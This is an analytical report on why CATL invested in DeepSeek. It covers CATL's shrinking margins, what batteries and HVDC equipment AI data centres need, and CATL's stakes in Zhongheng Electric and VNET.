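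Such a rule could create a large demand for batteries. Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 megawatts and its solar farm can run it directly for eight hours a day. Direct solar power covers a third of its needs, so batteries would have to supply another 1.1 gigawatt-hours a day to bring the share to 80%. Wind farms, which can also generate at night, would reduce that amount. Operators would need few batteries or none if they could meet the target by buying enough green power over a whole year, regardless of the hour at which it is generated.

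Ni stressed a separate difficulty, which is keeping the supply steady. A grid with ample power overall can still struggle when a single customer's demand jumps within moments. CATL's best-known Chinese example is modest. The company helped build a storage system of about 36 megawatt-hours at SenseTime's computing centre in the Lingang district of Shanghai, and 虎嗅网 noted that SenseTime itself developed the software that coordinates the batteries with the computing work. A CATL press release carried by AAP describes a much larger system abroad, with a capacity of 19 gigawatt-hours, for a data centre of Masdar, the state-owned renewable energy company of the United Arab Emirates. That is more than 500 times the size of the Lingang system.

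The cost argument is weaker than it first appears. According to an analysis on cnyes, a Taiwanese finance site, Chinese AI chips need more electricity for the same calculation because they are made with older processes. In its comparison, a Huawei system does nearly twice the computing of an Nvidia system but uses 4.1 times the power. At the site's illustrative prices of $0.08 per kilowatt-hour in China and $0.12 in the United States, the Chinese operator would pay about 40% more for electricity per calculation. If these figures are roughly right, the chip shortage raises China's demand for power, because developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to use less efficient ones. But electricity is such a small part of the cost of advanced computing that paying 40% more for it would not stop a developer from expanding.

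Data centres in parts of the United States and Europe have a problem with delays in connecting to the grid. Neither DoNews nor 虎嗅网 gives an example from China, so this part of the reply is possible but not shown.

CATL's claim that energy is the binding constraint therefore looks wrong for DeepSeek, which is short of advanced chips. This does limited damage to CATL's sales plans, because an operator will buy batteries if a rule requires green power or if storage lowers its bills, even when the grid can supply all the electricity it wants. But it weakens the case for the stake, because DeepSeek has much less need for an energy company as a shareholder if power is not its main constraint.

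### Whether CATL needs a new market

CATL's battery business is growing quickly and becoming less profitable. Its *2026年第三季度报告* (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of 165.2 billion yuan, up 58.6% from a year earlier, and net profit of 21.2 billion yuan, up only 14.5%. The gap between the two growth rates had widened all year. The table shows growth from the same quarter of 2025 and gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs.

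| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue growth | Net profit growth | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52.5% | 48.5% | about 25% |
| Second | 56.9% | 36.4% | 23.15% |
| Third | 58.6% | 14.5% | 20.69% |

CATL's gross margin was 28.21% in the last quarter of 2025, according to 虎嗅网. Its Shenzhen shares fell 12% on 21 October in reaction to the October results, and closed the next day at less than half the year's high.

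Competition was only one of the causes. According to Caijing's *宁德时代三季度财报究竟如何？* (2026), management first cited the mix of products. Storage batteries made up about a quarter of sales by volume, and most were standard cells and simple modules that earn little. The government had also cut the tax rebate on battery exports from 9% to 6% in April and introduced a 2% consumption tax on batteries in September. Raw materials became more expensive too. Yicai reported that the price of lithium carbonate, a main ingredient, rose from under 60,000 yuan a tonne in mid-2025 to more than 210,000 in June 2026 before falling back.

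Competition makes these costs hard to pass on. 虎嗅网 reported that carmakers such as Li Auto and Xiaomi had begun buying batteries for some models from smaller suppliers, which gives them a rival price to bargain with. The consumption tax cost CATL about 1 billion yuan in September alone. At that pace it would cost about 3 billion yuan a quarter, a seventh of the third quarter's profit, unless customers agreed to share it. The tax rate will double to 4% in September 2027. CATL's share of the Chinese market for batteries for trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles fell from 61% in 2024 to 44% in the first nine months of 2026, Caijing found. Its share of the world market for vehicle batteries nevertheless rose to 39.4% in the first eight months of the year.

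JPMorgan came to a similar view before the results appeared. Yicai reported that the bank lowered its rating on CATL's Hong Kong shares from overweight to neutral and cut its target price from HK$725 to HK$500. JPMorgan thought demand for batteries in 2027 would exceed the market's expectations by 20% to 25%, but it expected carmakers, under pressure from taxes and trade barriers, to push some of their costs on to battery suppliers. It kept its overweight rating on the Shenzhen shares because it thought smaller battery makers would suffer more than CATL, which might end up with more loyal customers. If JPMorgan is right, CATL needs better margins, and a new market would help only if it were more profitable than the existing ones.

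Falling profits on storage batteries complicate the electricity argument, since data centres would be a market for storage. CATL's storage revenue grew by 87.5% in the first half of 2026, according to EnergyTrend's *CATL* (2026), but its profit per watt-hour of storage was nearly 40% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier, 虎嗅网 reported. Storage used to earn more than vehicle batteries and now earns about the same. Selling data centres the same standard cells would do little for CATL's margins. To improve them, it would have to sell complete power systems, which are designed for the customer and harder for rivals to copy. CATL seems to expect this, judging by the headline of SMM's *CATL Highlights Data Center Power as a Promising High Quality Growth Market*.

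The timing also fits the second round better than the first. When CATL agreed to invest in DeepSeek in the spring, it had more orders than it could comfortably fill. In March management told investors that it had lost some orders in 2025 for lack of capacity, and in April it said that its factories were running at 85% to 90% of capacity. Profit for the first half rose by 42%. CATL had seen the danger by then. In November 2025 Zeng had criticised Chinese battery makers for a race to the bottom in prices, in a speech that Jia translated in *CATL's Robin Zeng*. But CATL's margins were only starting to slip, and management expected them to stay broadly stable for the year. By 15 September, when CATL announced its part in two of the funds that bought into the second round, the lower export rebate had applied for more than five months and the consumption tax for two weeks.

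Several commentators see the stake as part of a larger plan. *CATL redraws AI ambitions with DeepSeek, VNET and an energy-first strategy* (Li, 2026) placed CATL at the "energy layer" of AI computing, and Morgan Stanley, according to DoNews, called it a power-infrastructure giant for the AI era. *宁王的资本局，神似英伟达* (刘, 2026) compared CATL with Nvidia, which invests in AI developers and cloud companies and so increases demand for its own chips. The article quoted Zeng as saying that batteries are only one pillar of the structure CATL wants to build, and that it will buy abilities it cannot develop quickly enough. The comparison with Nvidia overstates how much CATL's investment could increase demand for its batteries. A model developer spends much of the money it raises on chips, so some of Nvidia's investment comes back as orders. Very little of DeepSeek's spending on computing would go on batteries,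 even if CATL supplied all of them.

According to 虎嗅网, CATL needed to reassure its shareholders after the October results, and a place on DeepSeek's much-coveted list of investors gave it an AI story to tell them, whether or not it sold DeepSeek anything. This may describe how the news helped CATL, but it cannot explain the original decision, because CATL first invested four months before the slump. The news did not immediately help the share price either, which fell another 3.3% in Shenzhen on 22 October, the day foreign media reported CATL's part in the second round.

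## What a battery maker can sell to an AI data centre

An AI data centre can use batteries to smooth the rapid swings in demand that AI training causes, provide backup during a power cut, and store solar or wind power for later. It also needs power electronics, the equipment that converts electricity from one voltage or form to another. Storing renewable power takes by far the most batteries, and CATL already makes the large systems for it. CATL has achieved less so far in the other areas.

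### From the grid to the chip

Electricity reaches a data centre at thousands of volts, but the processors run at about one. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps in between. The grid supplies alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, and a substation on the site lowers its voltage. The power then flows through uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which contain backup batteries, and through distribution units to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Chips need current that flows one way, so equipment in the rack converts the supply to direct current, traditionally at 48 volts. Circuits beside the processor lower that to about 1 volt.

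Batteries can go in three places between the grid and the servers. Container-sized ones stand outdoors near the substation and serve the whole site. UPS batteries are usually in the building's electrical rooms, and the smallest units sit in the racks or next to them. A battery can smooth demand only for the equipment between itself and the grid, so the wiring between the battery and the servers still carries the full swings in demand.

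### Smoothing the load swings of AI training

To train a large model, tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, work in step. They all calculate, pause to exchange results, and calculate again. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a joint study by Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, measured how this affects power demand during a large training job. A GPU draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and can fall almost to idle during a pause. Because all the GPUs pause together, the demand of a single data centre can swing by tens of megawatts. Most of the variation in the job studied repeated between 0.2 and 3 times a second.

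Jensen and colleagues estimated that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 megawatts while communicating, dropping from one to the other in milliseconds. Even a fast gas turbine can change its output by only 10 to 20 megawatts a minute, so the drop may push the grid's voltage and frequency out of their safe range. Regular swings are also dangerous, because oscillations can grow if their rhythm matches the natural frequency of a turbine shaft or a long power line. Choukse and colleagues noted that a faulty generating unit in Florida set off such oscillations in January 2019, with swings of about 200 megawatts that stopped only when the unit shut down. A large training job could produce bigger swings.

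In a speech on 15 October 2026, Zeng said that a surge in demand from AI data centres had nearly destabilised or even paralysed a grid in China. The published account does not give the place or date of the incident. Zeng said CATL handles such loads with high-power cells and control systems that respond within milliseconds.

Batteries are only one of the remedies, however. Choukse and colleagues compared three:

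- Software can give GPUs pointless calculations during the pauses. This needs no new equipment, but it wastes energy and slowed the real work by up to 5%.
- Newer Nvidia chips can hold their own power above a set minimum. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of full power, training used 10.5% more energy.
- Batteries or other energy stores in the racks waste little energy but cost more to install.

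The study recommended combining energy storage in the racks with one of the first two methods, and adding large site batteries for even bigger training sites. Oracle, which rents out computing power, chose software. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* explains that the company could deploy the software quickly on machines it already had, and that the smoothing features in some newer Nvidia racks last only one to two years, depending on use.

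CATL specialises in large site batteries, which are not the obvious choice for this work. Jensen and colleagues, who were arguing for a battery system in each rack and had tested theirs on a 10-kilowatt prototype, raised three objections to site batteries. Power swings pass through the site's internal wiring before the battery absorbs them, the operator must buy enough capacity for the expected peak at the start, and a single failure can expose the grid to the full swings. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) favoured site batteries over UPS batteries, which run for only minutes and are not meant for constant smoothing, but it also found that controlling site batteries well enough remains an unsolved problem.

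Nvidia wants to handle the fastest swings in power demand with as little storage as possible. Its white paper *800 VDC Architecture* recommends small energy stores, such as capacitors, in or near the racks. Each power supply in Nvidia's new power rack stores 1,200 joules, about a third of a watt-hour. Larger batteries would go at the grid connection, where an operator may need them to meet the grid's rules. Suppliers of capacitors and software could therefore win much of the business of smoothing demand.

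### Backup during an outage

When the grid fails, the UPS batteries take over at once and run the servers until another source, usually a diesel generator, is ready. Every large data centre needs this protection, but the batteries only have to last a short time. Huntington and Tu wrote that four battery units in Nvidia's power rack together supply 80 kilowatts for 60 seconds. That is about 1.3 kilowatt-hours, a small fraction of what an electric car's battery holds.

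Operators also rarely use their backup batteries. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found operators had used uninterruptible power supply (UPS) batteries for less than 0.1% of their working life. Some suppliers now sell UPSs that also support the grid or smooth the load. This gives the operator more for its money, but it may not increase the number of batteries it buys.

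### Storing solar and wind power

A battery that powers a data centre overnight with stored solar energy has to run for hours, so it is much larger than a backup battery. It can also reduce the site's use of grid power when that power is scarce or expensive. Song and colleagues illustrated this with a 60-megawatt data centre that discharges its own battery between 18:00 and 21:00.

Operators could instead postpone some computing. According to Song and colleagues, training jobs are easier to interrupt than services that customers are using. In one trial on a 130-kilowatt GPU cluster, software reduced the power draw on request without harming the priority jobs.

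But postponing work leaves expensive machines idle. If a 19-million-yuan Nvidia server lasts five years, leaving it idle for four hours a day wastes over 600,000 yuan of its value each year, about nine times its annual electricity bill. An operator that has to match its demand to solar power would therefore usually do better to buy batteries.

### How much battery a 100-megawatt site needs

Suppose a data centre draws a steady 100 megawatts, except when training makes its demand swing by 50 megawatts. The energy a battery must hold is the power it supplies multiplied by how long it supplies it.

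| Use | Calculation | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing a 50-megawatt swing for 5 seconds | 50 MW × 5 s | about 70 kilowatt-hours |
| Backup for 15 minutes | 100 MW × 0.25 h | 25 megawatt-hours |
| Stored solar power for four hours | 100 MW × 4 h | 400 megawatt-hours |

Storing solar power takes 16 times as much battery capacity as backup and nearly 6,000 times as much as smoothing. The capacity calculated for smoothing is too low in practice, because no ordinary cell can release all its energy in five seconds. Cells that can empty in six minutes, which is fast, would need 5 megawatt-hours of capacity to deliver 50 megawatts, still only a little over 1% of the solar battery's capacity. The solar battery, which is assumed to store four hours of power, is itself small compared with the 1.1 gigawatt-hours calculated earlier for China's green-power target.

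So CATL's battery sales to data centres depend mostly on whether operators store renewable power. A 100-megawatt site that can meet its green-power target on paper may need only 25 megawatt-hours of batteries for backup. Even a site with 400 megawatt-hours of batteries would be a small customer for CATL, which sold enough storage batteries for about 160 such sites in the third quarter of 2026.

The market for storage in AI data centres is small but growing. *储能企业加速入局AIDC赛道* (殷, 2026) reported that suppliers shipped 10 gigawatt-hours worldwide for this use in the first five months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Some forecasters expected 30 gigawatt-hours for the full year. Manufacturers shipped 461 gigawatt-hours of lithium-ion storage batteries for all purposes in the first half of the year, so AI data centres probably accounted for less than 3% of shipments.

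The brokerage CLSA estimated that China's plans for AI data centres could add 125 gigawatt-hours of storage demand over five years, according to 智通财经's *里昂：中国AIDC建设规划惠及储能电池需求 个股最偏好宁德时代(03750)* (2026). That would add about 5% a year to the demand CLSA forecast for China in 2026. The total could be much higher if operators install more hours of storage. CITIC Securities, cited by 殷, expects China to add 78.5 gigawatts of data centres between 2026 and 2030. Four hours of storage for all of that capacity would total 314 gigawatt-hours, two and a half times CLSA's estimate. Caixin's *宁德时代拓展新业务 5个月内入股三家AIDC相关公司* (2026) described CATL's investments in the field as a bet made before the market takes off, and said short-term demand for storage was fairly limited.

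### Direct current to the racks

CATL could also sell equipment that carries power to the racks as direct current. In the usual alternating-current system, the UPS converts the supply to direct current, which its batteries need, and then back to alternating current. The rack then converts it to direct current again. Each conversion loses some energy as heat.

High-voltage direct current (HVDC) avoids converting power back to alternating current. Chinese operators have used it in data centres for more than a decade, usually at 240 or 336 volts, and Nvidia proposes 800 volts.

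| | Usual chain | Chinese HVDC | Nvidia's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply to the rack | alternating current, often 415 or 480 volts | direct current, 240 or 336 volts | direct current, 800 volts |
| Conversions between alternating and direct current | three | one | one |
| Where backup batteries connect | inside the UPS | to the direct-current line | to the direct-current line or in a power rack |

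Nvidia says its design improves efficiency from grid to chip by up to 5%. At a 100-megawatt site, this would save up to 5 megawatts, worth about $3.5 million a year at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour. These figures are a supplier's best case, and operators that already use HVDC would probably gain less.

Song and colleagues argued that the amount of current is a stronger reason for the change. An ordinary server rack drawing 10 kilowatts at 48 volts needs about 200 amps. A 1-megawatt rack at the same voltage would need about 20,000 amps, and the copper bars to carry that current would take up much of the rack. At 800 volts it would need 1,250 amps. According to Huntington and Tu, the first generation of Nvidia's rack power designs supports up to 145 kilowatts per rack, and the newest supports up to 330. The next will support 570 kilowatts, and later racks that run on 800 volts throughout will approach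 1 megawatt.

The switch to direct current will take years. Nvidia's first 800-volt power racks, which convert alternating current beside the servers, were due to enter production in the third quarter of 2026. Huntington and Tu did not expect systems that supply a whole row of racks before the third quarter of 2027. Equipment that converts power from the grid connection directly to 800 volts may follow around 2029. Alternating current remains the standard, and Nvidia intends the two to coexist.

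Delivering power as direct current requires few batteries, but it could help CATL sell them. Batteries store and release direct current, so they are easier to connect to an HVDC line and can respond faster to the servers. A company that supplies both batteries and HVDC equipment could also offer complete power systems. CATL's main expertise is in batteries, but it is buying into Zhongheng Electric, a Chinese maker of HVDC equipment.

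### CATL's products and the SenseTime project

CATL's most established products for data centres are large storage systems that it also sells to power companies. CATL named AI data centres among the sources of growing demand when it launched the 9-megawatt-hour TENER Stack in May 2025 (CATL, 2025). The 100-megawatt site in the example would need about 45 of these units for four hours of storage. CATL launched another high-capacity system, TENER+, at an energy trade fair in Melbourne in October 2026 (CATL, 2026).

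CATL is also introducing sodium-ion batteries, which use sodium in place of lithium. In April 2026 it presented a storage cell for installations that run for two to eight hours, including those at AI data centres. According to ESS News' *A closer look at CATL’s new sodium-ion battery* (2026), the cell fits the same casing as CATL's 587-amp-hour lithium cell, so customers can switch without redesigning the system. It holds only about half the charge, but CATL says it works from −40°C to 70°C and lasts more than 15,000 cycles. At one cycle a day, 15,000 cycles would take 41 years, so the long life is most useful to operators who charge and discharge several times a day. Sodium would also make CATL less exposed to the price of lithium. BEST Magazine reported that CATL expects sodium cells to match the cost of its cheaper lithium cells once it makes enough of them.

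These batteries were only beginning to reach the market in 2026. CATL released a complete sodium-ion system in June, with units of more than 30 megawatt-hours. GMT8Press' *CATL releases the world's first verified sodium-ion energy storage station solution* (2026) dated the first deliveries to September in China and June 2027 abroad. CATL's target for 2026 was 1 gigawatt-hour, enough for two and a half of the example sites if all of it went to data centres.

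There is less evidence that data centres use CATL's batteries for smoothing and backup. The published version of Zeng's October speech named no data centre that uses the high-power cells. According to a broker's note summarised in November by 中财网's *宁德时代产品进化驱动三重增长 容器储能+AI供电打开新空间* (2026), CATL's storage for computing sites was already in commercial use. The note described the company's fast-discharging batteries for server rooms as moving from backup to active control of the power supply, but said only that they might enter the main supply chain.

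In 2025 SenseTime launched a control platform for its Lingang data centre, where CATL helped build the energy storage system. SenseTime's partners on the platform were DaMao AI, which makes AI models for the energy industry, and CATL Capital, CATL's industrial investment arm. SenseTime's *SenseCore Jointly Launches "Computing-Power-Electricity Synergy Platform" to Build Green AI Data Center* describes software that predicts electricity supply and computing demand, then schedules both the computing work and the energy storage. DaMao AI helped SenseTime develop the model behind the software.

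The system makes predictions at 15-minute intervals and revises its decisions every five minutes. That is fast enough to move power or computing work to a better time of day but far too slow to counter swings that repeat every second. The Lingang project is therefore evidence that CATL can help a data centre manage its energy use, but not that its batteries can smooth the power demand of AI training. The batteries hold about 36 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 100-megawatt site for about 22 minutes. SenseTime reported saving 3 million kilowatt-hours a year, worth about $240,000 at $0.08 each, and credited the software and better operation of the building.

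### The main rivals

Tesla, which competes with CATL in large storage systems, won data-centre business in Lingang before CATL did. In May 2024 the state-owned Lingang Group agreed to buy Tesla's Megapack batteries for a data centre in the district, according to the Shanghai government's *Tesla unit seen lifting energy storage sector* (2024).

Chinese rivals offer similar technology. In December 2025, four months before CATL presented its sodium-ion storage cell, HiTHIUM (2025) launched a range for AI data centres that combines lithium and sodium batteries. It includes lithium systems that run for four or eight hours and a fast-discharging sodium system that runs for one hour. *CATL and Panasonic Pivot to AI Data Center Storage* listed BYD among the companies developing sodium storage, and Ampace, Shuangdeng, Highpower and Vision among those working on custom power systems for data centres.

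HyperStrong, a maker of storage systems, started building its own AI data centre in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, in September 2026 and plans to sell computing power from it. Wang Gang, who heads a cloud-computing industry association in the region, warned in an interview with 殷 that expertise in energy does not bring in computing customers. Wang added that computing equipment can be a generation behind within two or three years, whereas energy companies plan their investments over decades.

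CATL buys stakes in companies along the supply chain, including DeepSeek. Most of its competitors, including Sungrow and Shuangdeng, sell equipment to data centres without buying stakes in them, and 殷 reported that such sales account for most of the orders. A battery maker evidently does not need to own part of a data centre or a model developer to sell to one.

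## CATL's purchases in data-centre power and operation

CATL was already buying into the data-centre business when reports first linked it to DeepSeek on 22 May 2026. On 8 April it had signed an outline agreement to buy 49% of the company that controls Zhongheng Electric, which makes high-voltage direct-current (HVDC) power equipment. On 13 May a fund affiliated with CATL had agreed to buy up to 38.1% of VNET, which runs data centres across China and buys power equipment for them. Each deal brings some influence over the company. Both deals are much better documented than the DeepSeek investment because Zhongheng Electric and VNET are listed companies and the main terms appear in stock-exchange filings.

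### Zhongheng Electric

Zhongheng Electric, a Hangzhou company founded in 1996, makes HVDC systems for data centres, power supplies for telecoms networks and chargers for electric vehicles. Its customers include major Chinese technology firms and state-backed utilities, according to Chen in *CATL invests in China's Zhongheng Electric as AI demand surges*. Lynas, in *CATL invests $600 million in Chinese data center power business*, names Alibaba and Tencent among them and notes that the company has made equipment for 800 volts, the voltage Nvidia proposes.

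Zhongheng Electric is small by CATL's standards. In 2025 it had revenue of 2.14 billion yuan and net profit of 126 million, according to *2025年年报及2026年一季报点评* (王, 胡 and 侯, 2026). CATL took in almost as much revenue on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. Zhongheng's revenue grew by 8.9% in 2025 and 7.8% in the first quarter of 2026, so demand from AI had not yet caused a surge in its total sales. Its 2025 gross margin of 24.84% was above CATL's in the third quarter of 2026 but below CATL's at the end of 2025, so selling more equipment of this kind would not by itself restore CATL's margins.

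CATL is buying new shares in Hangzhou Zhongheng Technology Investment, the unlisted holding company that is Zhongheng Electric's controlling shareholder, not in Zhongheng Electric itself. Zhu Guoding and Bao Xiaoru owned all of the holding company before the deal. EnergyTrend's *RMB 4.1 Billion! CATL Takes Stake in Zhongheng Electric to Advance Cooperation* (2026) lists the holdings after completion as 49% for CATL, 35.7% for Zhu and 15.3% for Bao.

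Some reports turn this into 49% of the equipment maker. Caixin's *CATL Buys Into AI Data-Center Supply Chain* (2026), for example, opens with a 49% stake in a "power equipment supplier" before naming the holding company. CATL's indirect share of Zhongheng Electric is only 17.4%, according to a broker's note of 13 April 2026. The holding company must therefore own about 35.5% of Zhongheng Electric:

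49% × 35.5% ≈ 17.4%

The price is about 4.1 billion yuan, but CATL changed how it would pay. EnergyTrend reported in April that CATL planned to hand over nearly all of Times Tianyuan, its power-electronics subsidiary, at a value of 1.196 billion yuan and pay the rest in cash. Under the final agreements of mid-August, it hands over only 49% of the subsidiary, valued at 588 million yuan, and pays 3.51 billion in cash. Both versions value the whole subsidiary at 1.2 billion yuan. CATL is therefore paying about 600 million yuan more in cash and keeping a majority of a business that, under the April plan, would have gone to a company Zhu controls.

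These terms look favourable to CATL. If 49% of the holding company costs 4.1 billion yuan, the whole company is worth about 8.4 billion with CATL's contribution and about 4.3 billion without it. Assuming the holding company has no other large assets or debts, the deal values Zhongheng Electric at about 12 billion yuan. The stock market valued it at 22.4 billion on 29 April. News of the deal probably accounts for part of the gap. In mid-April Zhongheng Electric had to issue a notice because its shares had outperformed the market by more than 20 percentage points in three trading days. Any debts at the holding company would explain some of the rest.

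CATL's 17.4% share of Zhongheng Electric's 2025 profit would have been about 22 million yuan, a very small return on 4.1 billion yuan. The investment makes sense only if Zhongheng Electric grows a great deal or helps CATL sell more of its own products. CATL's payment goes to the holding company, so Zhongheng Electric receives none of it directly.

Zhu remains in control. Zhongheng Electric's *Announcement on Controlling Shareholder Signing Strategic Investment Cooperation Framework Agreement* (2026) stated that neither its controlling shareholder nor the person in ultimate control would change, and the August terms left both in place. But Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for a limited company to merge, amend its articles or raise new capital. With 49% of the holding company, CATL could normally block such decisions there. The broker's note adds that CATL will take part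 in governing the listed company but does not describe how.

### VNET

VNET, also known as 21Vianet or 世纪互联, is a Nasdaq-listed company that rents out space, power and network connections for other companies' servers in more than 30 Chinese cities. VNET (2026) reported over 7,000 corporate customers, including internet companies and government bodies. Operators like VNET choose the batteries and power systems for their buildings, which makes VNET a natural customer for CATL.

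VNET borrows heavily to build. Its liabilities rose from 25.4 billion yuan at the end of 2024 to 36.0 billion a year later, when they equalled 81% of its assets. It lost 133 million yuan in 2025 after making a profit of 248 million in 2024. These figures come from the seller's stock-exchange filing, Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings' *Very Substantial Disposal in Relation to the Disposal of Shares in VNET* (2026).

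Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings, an investment company listed in Hong Kong, had bought into VNET in 2023. It sold its entire holding of 650 million shares for $942 million, or about 6.4 billion yuan. The price of $1.45 a share was about twice VNET's net assets per share and valued the company at about $2.5 billion. All the money went to the seller, so the deal did not reduce VNET's debts.

VNET's founder, Josh Sheng Chen, needed a friendly buyer for these shares. He and his companies own only about 6% of VNET, and under a 2023 agreement Shandong Hi-Speed had voted its shares as he instructed. Bloomberg Law's *Vnet Founder Is Said to Mull Raising Stake to Ensure Control* (2025) reported that he was likely to lose effective control when that agreement ended. According to unnamed sources, he had asked insurers and private equity firms whether they would help finance a purchase of the stake. The CATL-affiliated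 fund bought the shares and signed a new voting agreement with him.

CATL's own part in the purchase is smaller than the headlines suggest. The buyers are two companies belonging to a partnership called PJ Millennium. A CATL subsidiary holds 29% of the partnership and a company called Green Alchemist holds 71%. The seller's filing names Green Alchemist's ultimate owner as Yuntian Zeng, and its description of the buyers mentions no relationship to CATL's chairman, Zeng Yuqun. If the partners paid in proportion to their shares, CATL spent about $273 million, or 1.9 billion yuan, for an indirect interest of 11%:

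29% × 38.1% ≈ 11%

CATL does not control the partnership either. Its general partner belongs to the investment firm Lochpine Capital. A CATL subsidiary owns 45% of Lochpine, and companies belonging to Wang Hongbo and Yee Chun Keung own the rest. CATL also has a 45% share of the fund manager Xiamen Puquan.

The buyers took the first 195 million shares on 24 August. On 21 September VNET announced that the deal was complete and that the buyers held about 38.1% of the company, National Business Daily reported.

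The contracts attached to PJ Millennium's *Schedule 13D* (2026), a disclosure to the US securities regulator, show how much influence the buyers gained. They may appoint one director, who also attends the committee that reviews VNET's budget and financing but has no vote there. VNET needs this director's consent to:

- merge, dissolve the company or change its main business
- sell assets worth more than 30% of the group's total
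- invest more than 300 million yuan in a year outside the approved budget
- issue new shares equal to 5% or more of the total in a year, with some exceptions

In return, the buyers agreed to support the founder's control. The contract requires them to vote about half of their shares as he instructs for two years from closing, and the two sides may extend this by another two years. The buyers may still vote these shares as they like on mergers, restructurings, bankruptcy and share buybacks. They may vote the other half, about 19% of VNET's shares, freely on any matter, although National Business Daily's account could give the impression that they vote all their shares as the founder instructs.

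These rights let the buyers stop VNET from changing course but do not let them choose its suppliers. The veto over unbudgeted investment comes closest, since it could give their director some say over large projects, but it does not guarantee that those projects will use CATL's batteries.

### Smaller investments in energy and AI

CATL has also bought into several younger companies, including DaMao AI (达卯科技), the energy-software firm that helped SenseTime build its control platform at Lingang. Another is 深度智控, a Nanjing company founded in 2018 that develops control systems for buildings. 观点新媒体's *宁德时代入股物理AI公司深度智控 注册资本增至1655.98万元* (2026) reported on 28 August that Ningbo Wending, the CATL subsidiary that invested in DeepSeek's first round, had become a shareholder in 深度智控. Software from these firms could help a data centre schedule its power use or run its cooling.

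The fusion start-up Beta Fusion is a much longer-term bet. In June CATL led the start-up's first funding round, worth several hundred million yuan, as Yicai Global (2026) noted. Beta Fusion, founded in 2025, aims to generate power by using pulsed magnetic fields to compress hot plasma. The investment was CATL's first in nuclear fusion.

### DeepSeek beside the two large deals

| | Zhongheng Electric | VNET | DeepSeek |
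|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | makes power equipment | runs data centres | trains AI models |
| Total sum | about 4.1 billion yuan, partly in a subsidiary's shares | about 6.4 billion yuan | about 15 billion yuan over two rounds |
| Share | 17.4%, through 49% of its holding company | 38.1% | about 2.8% |
| Who invested | CATL | a fund: 29% CATL, 71% Yuntian Zeng's company | CATL, its chairman's company and other investors |
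| CATL's own money | about 4.1 billion yuan | about 1.9 billion yuan | probably about 5 billion yuan |
| Votes | 49% in the holding company | about half follow the founder for two years; one board seat and vetoes | none |

CATL's own spending on the three investments comes to about 11 billion yuan, roughly half of its net profit for the third quarter of 2026. DeepSeek probably took the largest part and gave CATL the least influence. VNET was the better purchase for gaining influence over a buyer of power equipment, because the fund got a board seat and vetoes for less than half of what the CATL group paid for its DeepSeek stake.

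CATL's move into data centres does not seem to have depended on DeepSeek. CATL had a framework agreement for Zhongheng Electric before news of DeepSeek's fundraising broke, and neither infrastructure deal includes a condition involving a model developer. The DeepSeek investment may still be part of the same strategy.

### The claim of a closed chain from green power to computing

Caixin grouped Zhongheng Electric, VNET and DeepSeek as three investments by CATL in AI infrastructure within five months. Some commentary presents them as a closed chain. CATL's batteries would store solar and wind power, Zhongheng Electric's equipment would deliver it to the racks, VNET's buildings would house the chips, and DeepSeek would run its models on them. CATL could then profit as both a supplier and a shareholder. But owning shares in these companies does not create such a chain unless the companies also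 buy from one another.

CATL evidently has no exclusive claim to VNET's green-power projects. On 26 May, less than two weeks after agreeing to sell its VNET shares, Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings signed a framework agreement with the company. Shandong Hi-Speed's *Voluntary Announcement Entering into of Strategic Cooperation Framework Agreement* (2026) describes plans to build solar and wind plants for VNET's data centres and to invest jointly in energy storage. VNET may give Shandong Hi-Speed priority over competitors that offer equivalent terms. The framework is not legally binding, and Shandong Hi-Speed could choose CATL's batteries for the storage.

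CATL signed a cooperation agreement with Zhongheng Electric in addition to the investment. EnergyTrend's summary of the agreement is vague about data centres. It names the Zhongheng subsidiaries that will work with CATL on vehicle charging and on power systems and energy trading, while for computing it mentions only "strategic cooperation" in infrastructure. The two companies' products fit together, but the summary contains no order or purchase target.

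CATL and VNET signed a cooperation agreement on 18 August. According to Eastmoney, they plan to combine gigawatt-scale sites that join power supply and computing, a network of smaller sites, and what they call a "zero-carbon token" ecosystem. The system is to be based on direct current and direct connections to green power. The published account gives no volumes, prices or delivery dates.

The fund's contract with VNET is firmer. VNET must use "commercially reasonable efforts" to help the buyers and their affiliates coordinate computing with electricity, and must help the buyers build expertise in AI data centres. Of the terms in the published contracts, these come closest to a commercial benefit for CATL, but they do not require VNET to buy anything. They may not cover CATL directly, because the contract defines an affiliate by control and VNET described the fund's general partner as an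 affiliate that CATL does not control.

VNET could become a useful customer, though its orders would be small relative to CATL's total sales. Four hours of storage for all 1,007 megawatts of VNET's wholesale data centres would require about 4 gigawatt-hours of batteries, or 6% of the storage batteries CATL sold in the third quarter. Future sites would add to this, but VNET may be more valuable to CATL as a place to test complete power systems and show them to other operators.

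The final link, between VNET and DeepSeek, appears only in commentary. No published agreement commits DeepSeek to rent space from VNET, and DeepSeek is planning its own data centre. CATL could not force either company into such a deal, because Liang controls DeepSeek and Josh Sheng Chen controls VNET.

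## Whether the stake can pay through orders or through a higher valuation

CATL can profit from its DeepSeek stake if DeepSeek buys CATL's equipment or if the shares rise in value. No order from DeepSeek was publicly known as of early December 2026, and even a very large one would earn back less than 4% of the 15 billion yuan that the CATL group paid. The shares have already gained more than that on paper, but CATL cannot sell them yet.

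### The data centre at Ulanqab

DeepSeek's clearest need for power equipment is the data centre it plans at Ulanqab, about 350 kilometres north-west of Beijing. Job advertisements revealed the plan in April 2026, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). DeepSeek may already have been renting computing capacity in the city. *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (刘溪禾, 2026) reported that the city's big-data bureau listed DeepSeek with Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu among the companies training models there.

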